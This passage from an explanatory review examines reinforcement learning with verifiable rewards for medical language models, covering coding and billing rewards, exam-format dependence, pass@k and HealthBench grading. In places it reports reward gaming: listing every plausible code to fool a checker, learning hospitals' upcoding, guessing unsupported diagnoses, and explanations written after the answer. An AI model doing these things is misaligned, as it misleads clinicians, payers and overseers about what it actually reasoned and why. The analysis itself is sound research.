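Definitions of disease also change. In August 2026, *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026) replaced the numbered types of heart attack with three classes: primary, secondary and procedure-related. A heart attack caused by a spontaneous tear in a coronary artery used to be type 2 and is now primary. Other former type 2 cases count as secondary only if there is a narrowed artery or imaging evidence of damage, so some no longer count as heart attacks. No table can convert the old labels into the new ones, because the conversion depends on details of each case. When the definition appeared, the World Health Organization was still reviewing the proposed ICD-11 codes for the new classes.

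*Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) reports noise in labels converted from the ninth revision of the ICD to the tenth. When codes change, the list of valid codes is easy to replace. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), which worked with 74,719 American diagnosis codes, lets users load a new list as a text file, and a verifier can be updated the same way. But a model that learned the old codes during training will keep producing them until someone retrains it or gives it the new list to consult.

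### Notes with many codes

A hospital stay usually has several diagnoses, so the verifier has to compare two lists. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, used the F1 score as the reward. It combines precision $P$, the share of the model's codes that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the recorded codes that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

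If the record contains four codes and the model lists three, two of them correct, precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and the reward, their harmonic mean (F1), is 0.57. Listing every plausible code would fool a checker that only searches for the correct ones, but this reward discourages it because the extra codes lower precision even as recall rises.

Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. With the full list of ICD-10 codes, the larger model scored at most 3.0 with prompting alone. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 52.0, and GRPO then raised it to 58.6. An older type of program that scores each code separately reached 59.6. With only the 50 most common codes, fine-tuning reached 73.0 and GRPO added only 0.6 points.

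These scores pool all the codes, so common diagnoses dominate. When every code counts equally, GRPO raised the larger model's score only from 20.0 to 20.6 and lowered the smaller model's from 11.8 to 10.8, even though the smaller model's pooled score rose. This is probably partly because rare codes seldom appear in rollouts, and each one makes little difference to the reward for a long list. Wang and colleagues gave the model some of its missed codes as hints during training, which helped only a little with rare codes.

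Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, raise a more basic objection to such hospital data. The codes cover the whole stay, but the notes may cover only part of it, so a model can lose points for omitting a condition that the notes never mention. Reinforcement learning on such cases would reward the model for guessing at diagnoses without evidence.

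Yuan and colleagues had experts label 207 outpatient notes using only what each note supported. On the test notes, the best model they tried without extra training, a 2024 version of Claude, scored 43.0 with exact matching and 53.8 when a code could differ in the last two levels of the hierarchy. These scores are out of date, but the 10.8-point gap shows how many codes that fail exact matching can still be close to correct.

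Even a perfect comparison of two lists of codes doesn't check everything a coder must do. *Hybrid-Code v2* points out that coders must also put the main reason for admission first and use a single combined code where one exists. For example, E11.65 covers both type 2 diabetes and high blood sugar. A model that gives a separate code for each has identified both conditions but would get no credit for either under exact matching.

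### Hospital billing groups

American hospitals also assign each stay to a single diagnosis-related group (DRG). Medicare, the public insurer for older people, uses this group to set the payment. The group depends on the main diagnosis or operation and on whether the patient had complications or other illnesses. A major complication generally raises the payment.

*Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes DRG-Sapphire, a model trained to choose among more than 700 diagnosis-related groups from a summary of the hospital stay. Its answer is easy to check against the recorded group, but that record shows how the hospital billed the stay. Hospitals have a financial reason to look for major complications and document them, so a model trained on their choices will learn any tendency to exaggerate along with the coding rules.

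The developers used version 34 of the groups, whose manual dates from 2016, and compared three rewards. The strict reward gave 2 points for the right group and 0 for any other valid group. The other two gave partial credit for getting either the main diagnosis or the level of complications right. Under one of them, "heart failure without major complications" earned 1.5 points when the correct group was heart failure with major complications. The strict reward worked best, with 40.1% accuracy against 38.5% and 38.1%. Partial credit didn't make the model noticeably better even at identifying the main diagnosis. The developers suspect that it reinforced easy, partly correct answers, much as in the example of the model that learns to answer I21.9. But the differences are small, and the result may not apply to other tasks.

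A larger obstacle was the models' lack of knowledge. Without fine-tuning on DRG cases, the Qwen2.5 models quickly learned the required format but never learned to produce correct groups. Medical records are private, so language models see little billing data in pretraining, unlike the textbook medicine behind exam questions. The rollouts therefore contained nothing useful to reinforce.

The developers therefore taught the model about the groups first. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the records and correct groups, asked it to write the reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on the results. With 2,362 of these examples, the model reached the 38.5% accuracy reported above after reinforcement learning with one of the partial-credit rewards. With about 118,000, it reached 52.8%, though this run also had more cases for reinforcement learning. Across the experiments, each doubling of the number of examples raised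 accuracy after reinforcement learning by roughly the same amount. The best model, which used 90% of the data for fine-tuning and 10% for reinforcement learning, reached 54.8%, compared with 53.9% for the previous best system.

Reinforcement learning still added a good deal to what the model had learned by imitation. In the run with 118,000 examples, it raised accuracy from 44.6% to 52.8%, but the share of cases in which at least one of eight attempts was correct fell from 75.3% to 64.2%. The model had become more consistent but no longer found some correct answers that it could previously reach. This is probably a good trade for billing, because a hospital uses only one answer.

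DRG-Sapphire's main advantage over earlier systems is that it explains its choice. Four physicians reviewed 30 cases and gave the explanations a median of 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and accuracy. But during training the model tended to name the group first and explain it afterwards, as Med-RLVR had done for a time with exam questions. When the developers pushed the model to reason first, accuracy fell from 38.5% to 35.5%. The explanations may still help a doctor check the bill, but they are weak evidence of how the model chose the group.

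## Is the gain better clinical reasoning or better exam-taking?

A model's exam score can rise because the model works through cases more carefully or because it gets better at using the answer options, for instance by ruling out three implausible drugs and choosing the fourth. Patients don't arrive with a list of options, so only more careful work on the case would help a doctor using the model.

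### The same questions without the options

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, a set of practice cases for the later US licensing exams. The models answered first in the usual format, then in their own words with the options hidden. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each of these answers matched the key. In a third test, the models saw only the options and had to work out the question.

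The last two tests left out PubMedQA, whose options are always yes, no or maybe. On the other 2,576 questions, hiding the options lowered the average score of the twelve main models by 31 points:

| Questions | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0 | 59.3 |
| MedMCQA | 76.3 | 40.7 |
| MedBullets | 78.0 | 49.6 |
| All three | 82.3 | 50.9 |

Individual models lost between 24 and 40 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best without options, fell from 89.8 to 65.9.

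Lucky guesses explain little of this drop. A model that could answer 76.4% of the questions without options, and guessed at random among four options on the rest, would score 82.3%, so hiding the options would lower its score by only about 6 points. More likely, the models recognise answers they can't produce unaided or rule out wrong options, which is how Nananukul and Kejriwal interpret the drop.

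Still, 31 points probably overstates how much the models depend on the answer options, because some questions make little sense without them. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth. Many statements about that tooth are true, but the judge checked for the one in the answer key. Chen and colleagues removed such questions before training HuatuoGPT-o1 on free-text answers, whereas Nananukul and Kejriwal kept every question.

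The models also wrote much less when they had no answer options. Average token use per question, including the prompt, fell from about 2,180 to 690. The three models that lost the most accuracy, MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and Qwen 3.5 9B, also had the steepest falls in token use, by a factor of about nine to eleven. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models such as MedGemma more dependent on options, but shorter reasoning could explain the result equally well. Shorter reasoning can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, since Qwen 3.7 Plus used only a quarter fewer tokens and still lost 29 points.

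### Are the models remembering the questions?

These question sets are public, so a model may have seen them during its original training. In the third test, Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the hidden questions from their answer options, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, reconstructed 9.3%.

Reconstructing a question from its options doesn't necessarily require memorisation, because the options often reveal the subject. A list containing nitrofurantoin and ciprofloxacin, for example, suggests a question about a urinary infection. Nananukul and Kejriwal had two model raters examine 120 successful reconstructions. Both raters thought that 107 of them could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail that only memory could have supplied. In another check, the tested models were given the first half of each of 180 questions and asked to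 complete it. Telling them which dataset the question came from made their endings no closer to the original.

With answer options, the models scored 88.4% on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. Without options, they scored 62.9% and 48.4%. Part of the gap probably arises because easier questions are also easier to reconstruct. Even if memory explained the whole gap, it would have raised the average with options by only 1.3 points, from 81.0% to 82.3%. Memorisation is therefore a much smaller concern than the multiple-choice format.

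### Altered Polish exams

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tested 21 models on Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. They altered the questions in four ways:

- Where the options were combinations of numbered statements, the model had to list the true statements itself.
- Where an option said something like "C and D are correct", they removed it and asked for every correct answer.
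- In some questions, they replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct".
- They turned questions that made sense without options into open-ended ones.

On the questions altered in the first three ways, the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77.3% before the changes and 47.0% after them. Its score fell by 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. The average for the seven medical models fell from 44.9% to 17.3%.

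Some of this comes from stricter scoring, which required the model to give the exact set of correct statements or answers. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time gets all five right only 59% of the time. Replacing the correct option with "None of the answers is correct" is closer to a clinical problem, since the right diagnosis may be missing from a doctor's shortlist. But a model can also do better on this test by choosing that option too readily, which is why MediPhi, a small medical model, improved on the altered Polish exams.

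On the open-ended questions, Qwen3.5-122B scored 63.1% and the best medical model 46.5%. These scores are approximate because another model graded the answers, and its agreement with medical experts was 0.649 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Memorisation again seems a poor explanation for the original results, because Lasik and colleagues estimated that the models' exposure to the 2026 exam was no lower than their exposure to the 2015 and 2020 exams.

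Both studies show that a high exam score depends heavily on the format. They tested finished models, so they don't show whether RLVR increased that dependence. Researchers have to compare a model before and after RLVR to find out what the training changes.

### New ability or more reliable ability?

The usual comparison is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt,

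$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RLVR, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, though, the original model almost certainly solves both problems at least once, while the trained model solves only A. Training has made the model more reliable on A but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

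In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RLVR models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised its score at every number of attempts.

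Wen, Liu and colleagues objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that a base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. They counted a problem as solved only if a judge model also found the reasoning correct. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter RLVR model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had already checked for this problem by reading solutions to some of the hardest questions themselves. On a school mathematics test, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 questions they checked. The sample is small, but it suggests that luck doesn't account for all of the base models' success.

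Wen and colleagues also showed why a reward for the answer alone can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that incorrect reasoning does. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage of a rollout with correct reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so on average the training favours correct reasoning.

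Multiple-choice questions weaken the effect because they raise $\beta$, the rate at which incorrect reasoning still reaches the right answer. Suppose half the rollouts reason correctly and 95% of those succeed ($\alpha = 0.95$). If incorrect reasoning succeeds only 5% of the time, as it might on a problem with a numerical answer, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of +0.90. If the options are so easy to narrow down that incorrect reasoning succeeds 60% of the time, the advantage falls to +0.42. Exam training can still improve reasoning, but less efficiently.

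*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through RLVR training and found that some previously unsolvable problems became solvable, while a growing number of others became unsolvable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses should fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. Training may commit the model to a wrong approach before it samples a correct one.

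Imitating a few worked solutions may extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary RLVR changed pass@256 in mathematics by an average of −0.5 points. They then tried three rounds of a different method. In each round, they trained the model on a teacher model's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, then applied GRPO. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models. This supports the view that ordinary RLVR adds little new ability, but also shows that the limit isn't fixed.

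### The evidence from medicine

*When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban et al., 2026) applied the pass@k test to models that interpret medical images. It compared a general model with two medical models, OctoMed (trained with SFT) and QoQ-Med (trained with reinforcement learning). OctoMed outperformed the general model on both one attempt and several. On images of blood cells, it scored 76.0% on one attempt, compared with 13.2% for the general model and 14.0% for QoQ-Med. QoQ-Med often had a lower pass@k than the general model.

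Different developers trained the two medical models on different data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training method. Jeddi and colleagues therefore ran GRPO themselves on both the general model and OctoMed. GRPO raised accuracy on the type of image used in training, but the size of the gain depended on how often the model could already find the answer within 16 attempts. It made little difference on very different types of image.

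However, pass@k is a weak measure for multiple-choice questions. With four options, blind guessing finds the right one at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. DRG-Sapphire, the hospital billing model, provides a cleaner test because it chooses among far too many groups for guessing to work. Reinforcement learning made it more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find the right group at least once in eight attempts. Billing is a narrow task, but the result closely matches what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

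### Rewarding the reasons as well as the answer

Even a reliable answer can rest on bad reasons, and the explanation may come only afterwards, as Zhang and colleagues saw with Med-RLVR. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, tried to improve the reasoning by adding to the reward:

$$r = 10\,r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

The accuracy reward is 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise. The reasoning reward gives 1 point if the model puts its first impression and its analysis in one marked section and its conclusion in another. It adds 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. The consistency reward discourages irrelevant text, such as words in another language.

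Accuracy accounts for 10 of the 12 available points, but GRPO compares answers only within a group, so when every answer is correct, the smaller rewards determine which ones are reinforced. Suppose all five rollouts choose the right option, but one fails to refer back to its analysis and earns 11.5 points instead of 12. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that rollout gets an advantage of −2 and the other four get +0.5. With a reward for accuracy alone, this group would provide no training signal. The smaller rewards also decide when all five answers are wrong, so training then reinforces the wrong answers that have the best format.

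Gu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MedQA questions. They compared the new reward with plain GRPO, both from the original model and after SFT on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Training | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 46.8 | 10.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 50.4 | 49.9 | 12.6 |
| New reward | 52.4 | 55.1 | 14.9 |
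| SFT, then plain GRPO | 51.1 | 48.9 | 12.6 |
| SFT, then new reward (Clinical-R1) | 53.1 | 58.1 | 16.1 |

The 2-point gains on MedQA could be due to chance, since its test has only 1,273 questions. The gains of 5 and 9 points on MedMCQA are more convincing, especially as the model had not trained on that dataset.

Judge models also counted features of the reasoning. For the models trained without SFT, MedQA responses averaged 6.9 accurate, relevant medical facts after plain GRPO and 9.3 with the new reward. Links between the patient's findings and a medical conclusion averaged 4.1 and 5.4, respectively. Even as accuracy improved, unsupported or invented claims rose from an average of 0.7 per response before training to 1.2 after plain GRPO and 1.1 with the new reward.

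These counts are hard to interpret because plain GRPO also made the responses shorter, and a longer response has room for more facts. The reward checks the structure of the reasoning, not its medical accuracy. Gu and colleagues call the count of accurate facts "faithfulness", but in research on language models the word often means that the written reasoning determines the answer. To test that, they could have altered a step in the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. They acknowledge that the judge models may disagree with people and that the results need human evaluation.

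### How much would help at the bedside?

The coding and billing results are the best evidence that some of the gain remains when a model has no answer options to choose from. DRG-Sapphire had no shortlist, and reinforcement learning still raised its accuracy by 8 points. But it was trained and tested on the same task, whereas an exam-trained model would have to transfer its improvement to a new format.

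A direct test would compare the gain from RLVR with the answer options shown and with them hidden. Nananukul and Kejriwal made a similar comparison between larger and smaller models from the same developers. The larger models led by 10.1 points with options and by 13.4 without, so their advantage didn't depend on the options. If RLVR improves clinical reasoning, its gains should also persist without the options, and if it mainly improves exam technique, they should shrink. None of the studies here tests RLVR this way, so how much of the exam gain would remain is unknown.

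RLVR probably brings a modest benefit, mainly by helping models apply existing knowledge more reliably. This would be useful because a patient who asks a question usually gets one answer rather than the best of 256. It would help less when a doctor wants a list of possible diagnoses. If RLVR removes answers that a model gives only occasionally, a rare disease could disappear from the list even as the model's first choice becomes more accurate.

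## How do these models do when patients ask open questions?

Exam answers and billing codes cannot show how well a model advises a patient. Most developers now measure that with HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria from 262 physicians (Jin, Li and colleagues, *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, 2025). The physicians worked across 60 countries (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025).

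### How HealthBench scores an answer

Each conversation ends with a message from the user, who may be a patient or a health professional, and the model under test writes the next reply. The physicians' criteria for that conversation carry between −10 and +10 points each. A second model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the most points a reply could earn:

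$$s = \frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{met}} w_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from a test of their own medical assistant, DR. INFO. A doctor writes that a patient with haemophilia has a large joint bleed and that the patient's blood pressure is still falling after treatment. A reply earns 10 points for telling the doctor in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it never directs the doctor to emergency help. DR. INFO mentioned fluids but didn't tell the doctor to call for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, or −12%. An opening line about calling the intensive care team would have raised the score to 17/25, or 68%.

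OpenAI sorts the conversations into seven themes: emergencies, missing context, health care in different parts of the world, tasks with health data, fitting the language to the reader, uncertainty, and depth of answer. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, and instruction following. Developers often report results on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations that earlier models handled badly.

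HealthBench covers open questions much better than an exam does, but it grades a single reply, and its criteria can require very little of lifestyle advice. In another of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, the user wants a visit note with advice for a 50-year-old man whose blood pressure is 142/89. DR. INFO recommended a heart-healthy diet, 150 minutes of exercise a week, less alcohol and stress management. The reply earned full marks on two general criteria, one for correct, safe and complete content and one for format. The advice would suit almost anyone with raised blood pressure, and the criteria did not depend on what this man eats or is willing to change.

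The scores also depend heavily on the grader. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with two graders other than GPT-4.1:

| Grader | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's own result) | 53.0 | 22.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 |

A 27-point difference between graders is larger than most gains developers report from training, so comparisons are safest within one paper. Longer replies also tend to meet more criteria, and OpenAI's code includes an optional adjustment that subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies.

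### Exam-trained models beside their base models

The most direct test of the "verifiability bias" would be to compare models trained on exam questions with their general base models on HealthBench. Chen and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1 beat its base model by an average of 8 points on structured questions. But Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, count HuatuoGPT-o1 among the many medical models that still score poorly on HealthBench Hard, and they see a persistent gap between training on exam-style questions and realistic consultations. Small general models also score poorly on HealthBench Hard, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, scoring 0.

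OpenAI's scoring code for this test changes any average below zero to zero, so a model whose average rose from −20 to −5 would still score zero, as would one whose average fell further below zero. Scores on the hard subset therefore can't show whether exam training helps a weak model a little.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.2 for communication quality and 33.7 for instruction following, but only 6.4 for accuracy and 0 for both completeness and context awareness. Its replies read reasonably well but left out most of what the physicians wanted, and other small models may fail in the same way. Size alone doesn't explain the failure, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer and smaller model, scored 7.0, and training on HealthBench-style criteria raised that score to 27.5.

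Google's MedGemma-27B gives a clearer comparison, because both it and the general model it came from, Gemma-3-27B, score well above zero. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested the two under the same conditions:

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.9 | 87.4 |
| MedMCQA | 64.5 | 73.7 |
| MedXpertQA | 16.9 | 25.2 |
| HealthBench | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| HealthBench Hard | 29.1 | 25.4 |

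Medical training raised MedGemma's average score on four exam-style tests by 7.3 points but didn't raise its score on HealthBench, which uses open questions. Length explains part of this, since MedGemma's replies were about 10% shorter than the base model's. With scores adjusted for length, MedGemma was 0.8 points ahead of the base model on the full HealthBench test and 2.2 points behind on the hard subset.

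This is the pattern that QuarkMed's developers described, but it can't be attributed to RLVR. Google hasn't published MedGemma's training data or the details of its training pipeline, so the exam gains could have come largely from imitation. A proper test would train one base model with RLVR on exam questions alone and report its HealthBench scores before and after, allowing scores below zero.

### QuarkMed's results by type of task

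QuarkMed's developers published no HealthBench scores, but they did compare the model with others on many kinds of task. Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, is the most useful comparison. The exam rows in this table come from a private set of questions based on China's qualification exams for health professionals:

| Test | Qwen3-32B | QuarkMed |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with several correct options | 33.9% | 55.7% |
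| Exam case analysis | 38.6% | 49.9% |
| DiagnosisArena (diagnosis from case reports) | 52.2% | 61.9% |
| Exam questions with one correct option | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| MedQA | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| MediQ (diagnosis questions) | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| CMB-clin (free-text answers about real cases) | 3.50 | 3.50 |

CMB-clin, the one free-text test, is poor at detecting differences between models, so the tie there is weak support for the claim, even alongside the large leads on checkable tasks. The ten models that Li and colleagues tested all scored between 3.07 and 3.70 on its four-point scale, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest overall average, scored only 3.52. CMB-clin's questions also concern diagnosis and treatment rather than counselling, and DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers.

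QuarkMed's lead on questions with several correct options probably reflects familiarity with the exam format as well as medical knowledge. GPT-4o answered 75.6% of single-answer questions correctly but only 3.6% of multiple-answer ones, which suggests that it often chose the wrong number of options. QuarkMed may have learned from exam practice how many options are usually correct. On MedQA, whose answers are also easy to check, QuarkMed was slightly behind.

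The bigger problem is that the table, like QuarkMed's diagnosis results, compares two finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of RLVR. Li and colleagues don't name QuarkMed's base model or give its scores before reinforcement learning. The later stage with preference rewards should also have improved QuarkMed's free-text answers. With GRPO in that stage, the model scored 3.84 out of 5 for overall answer quality, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.60. The published results don't show that QuarkMed neglects counselling.

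### Training on written answers

Other kinds of training can change the two abilities in quite different proportions. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned six general models on about 534,000 medical questions with answers written by gpt-oss-120b. The questions included exam items, patients' questions, clinical cases and questions drawn from treatment guidelines. This was supervised fine-tuning, not RLVR. The table gives the change in points for each model:

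| Base model | Four exam-style tests | HealthBench | HealthBench, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | +5.3 | +10.0 | +4.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | +4.9 | +15.0 | +9.1 |
| Apertus-8B | +3.3 | +16.1 | +6.1 |
| EuroLLM-22B | +0.2 | +3.5 | −3.3 |
| EuroLLM-9B | −0.2 | +15.3 | +8.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.6 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Most of these models improved more on open questions than on exam questions, the reverse of MedGemma's result. EuroLLM-9B gained 15 points on HealthBench while its exam average did not change. So nothing inherent to open questions prevents training from improving the answers.

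However, much of the gain came from longer replies, and two of the six gains became losses after the length adjustment. Apertus-8B's average reply grew from about 1,600 characters to 5,000. In four of the models, completeness rose by 19 to 32 points, but accuracy rose by only 4 to 7. Communication quality fell in four of the six models. A long reply that covers every possibility can score well on completeness and still be hard for a worried patient to use.

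Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also used three models as judges to compare six models' answers before and after fine-tuning, on 516 cases that clinicians had written to expose models' errors. The judges preferred the fine-tuned version for five of the six models, by as much as 89.7% to 10.3% for Apertus-70B. Their preferences about Apertus-70B's answers showed almost no link with length, so at least that model seems to have improved in ways other than writing longer answers.

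### When one ability improves at the other's expense

Training that improves a model's answers to open questions can also lower its exam scores. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), reinforcement learning against checklists of medical criteria raised Qwen3-32B's score on HealthBench Hard from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered its score on the MedXpertQA exam from 22.4 to 17.6. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar result at the Korean company NAVER, which fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B on consultation dialogues. The model's HealthBench scores improved, but its accuracy fell on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, even though the training data included multiple-choice examples.

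NAVER attributes the conflict to differences in the kind of answer each task needs and the feedback available. It therefore trained separate specialist models. Those for exam questions and diagnosis were trained with answer matching, and the one for consultations with example answers and checklists. A single model then learned from all of them. With extended reasoning switched on, this model scored 51.5 on HealthBench Hard, up from 23.8 for the original Gemma model. With reasoning switched off, the score rose from 23.0 to 41.9, and none of the four multiple-choice scores fell.

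The trade-off is therefore avoidable. ConRub-Med's main model, which started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, gained 32.7 points on HealthBench Hard and also scored higher on MedXpertQA than the other open models in its comparison. But NAVER got the improvement on consultations by training for them, and these results give no evidence that practice on exam questions would have produced it.

### How the strongest models do now

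Among general models, skill at exams and skill at open questions are related but far from identical. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on 19 tests with checkable answers and separately on a group of open-ended tests. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the checkable tests and eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 came fifth on the checkable tests and first on the open-ended ones, while Baichuan M3, a Chinese medical model, came eighth and third.

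The judges may have influenced this ranking. GPT-5 mini graded HealthBench alone and most of the other open-ended tests with one other model, and it may give higher scores to answers in the style of its own family. Some of the open-ended tests also require a diagnosis, which has a reference answer. But *KMed-31B Technical Report* shows a similar pattern for newer models. Gemma-4-31B matched GPT-5.6 Sol on MedXpertQA but was far behind it on both HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional, a newer test for professional use. Muse-Glimmer-30B did well on the HealthBench tests but poorly on MedXpertQA.

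The best scores on open questions have still risen quickly. GPT-4.1 scored 13.2 on HealthBench Hard in Wang and colleagues' comparison, and GPT-5 scored 46.2. In October 2026, *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open model with 27 billion parameters scored 70.1 on the full HealthBench and 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The team trained the model with reinforcement learning from start to finish, mixing in answers from stronger models until it could do better by itself.

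Those results are the best argument against a permanent gap. They also fit the narrower claim that models improve at what they are rewarded for, because the high-scoring medical models were trained to give open-ended answers. General-purpose models have improved less steadily. Ravichandran and colleagues list GPT-5 at 46 on HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.1 at 40 and GPT-5.2 at 42. They report 68 for DR. INFO, which searches medical sources before it answers, but they were testing their own product. The scoring rule they describe would also raise the result, because it sets each reply's negative score to zero, while OpenAI's code does this only to the final average.

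Medical specialisation doesn't guarantee better advice, because developers train "medical" models in many different ways. Warner and colleagues found that the six medical models they tested usually beat their general counterparts. But in *LiveMedBench* (2026), which grades answers to clinical cases against checklists, specialised medical models as a group scored below both the leading commercial models and general open ones. Even the top models on that benchmark often gave advice without asking for missing information.

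Average scores also hide unreliable answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a survey covering models from 2025, reports that HealthBench scores fall by about a third when they are based on the worst of several attempts at each conversation instead of the average. The models' weak points included emergencies and missing context. A patient usually sees only one attempt and can't tell whether it is a bad one.

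### Follow-up questions and real users

Patients rarely stop after one question. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested five models on conversations made from real patients' questions, and a judge model scored each answer out of 100. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on the first question, 64.3 on the second and 59.0 on the third. Claude Haiku fell further, from 72.3 to 47.3, and the other three models also declined. A score for the first reply therefore overstates how well the models handle later questions. The decline doesn't prove that they lose track of the conversation, because follow-up questions may be harder in themselves.

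HealthBench also supplies the user's messages in advance. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when real people write their own. They gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, with choices ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

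When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. Participants often left out important details and didn't always accept the models' correct suggestions.

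All three chatbots are now old, and the study didn't test RLVR. Newer models would probably ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly. But the models working alone already identified 94.9% of conditions correctly, so more medical knowledge could have closed very little of the 60-point gap. Most of the loss occurred in the exchange with the user, which exam questions leave out.

The result may be different when the user is a clinician. Ravichandran and colleagues cite a trial at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, in which clinicians who used an OpenAI-based assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A clinician knows which findings to enter and can recognise a poor suggestion. Most patients can't do either, so a chatbot that advises them directly has to do more to draw out the relevant findings and check its own suggestions.

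## Why does the training signal miss counselling?

An answer-matching verifier scores only the part of an answer that it can compare with the answer key. The rest can change during training, but the reward does not measure it.

### Eight correct answers with the same reward

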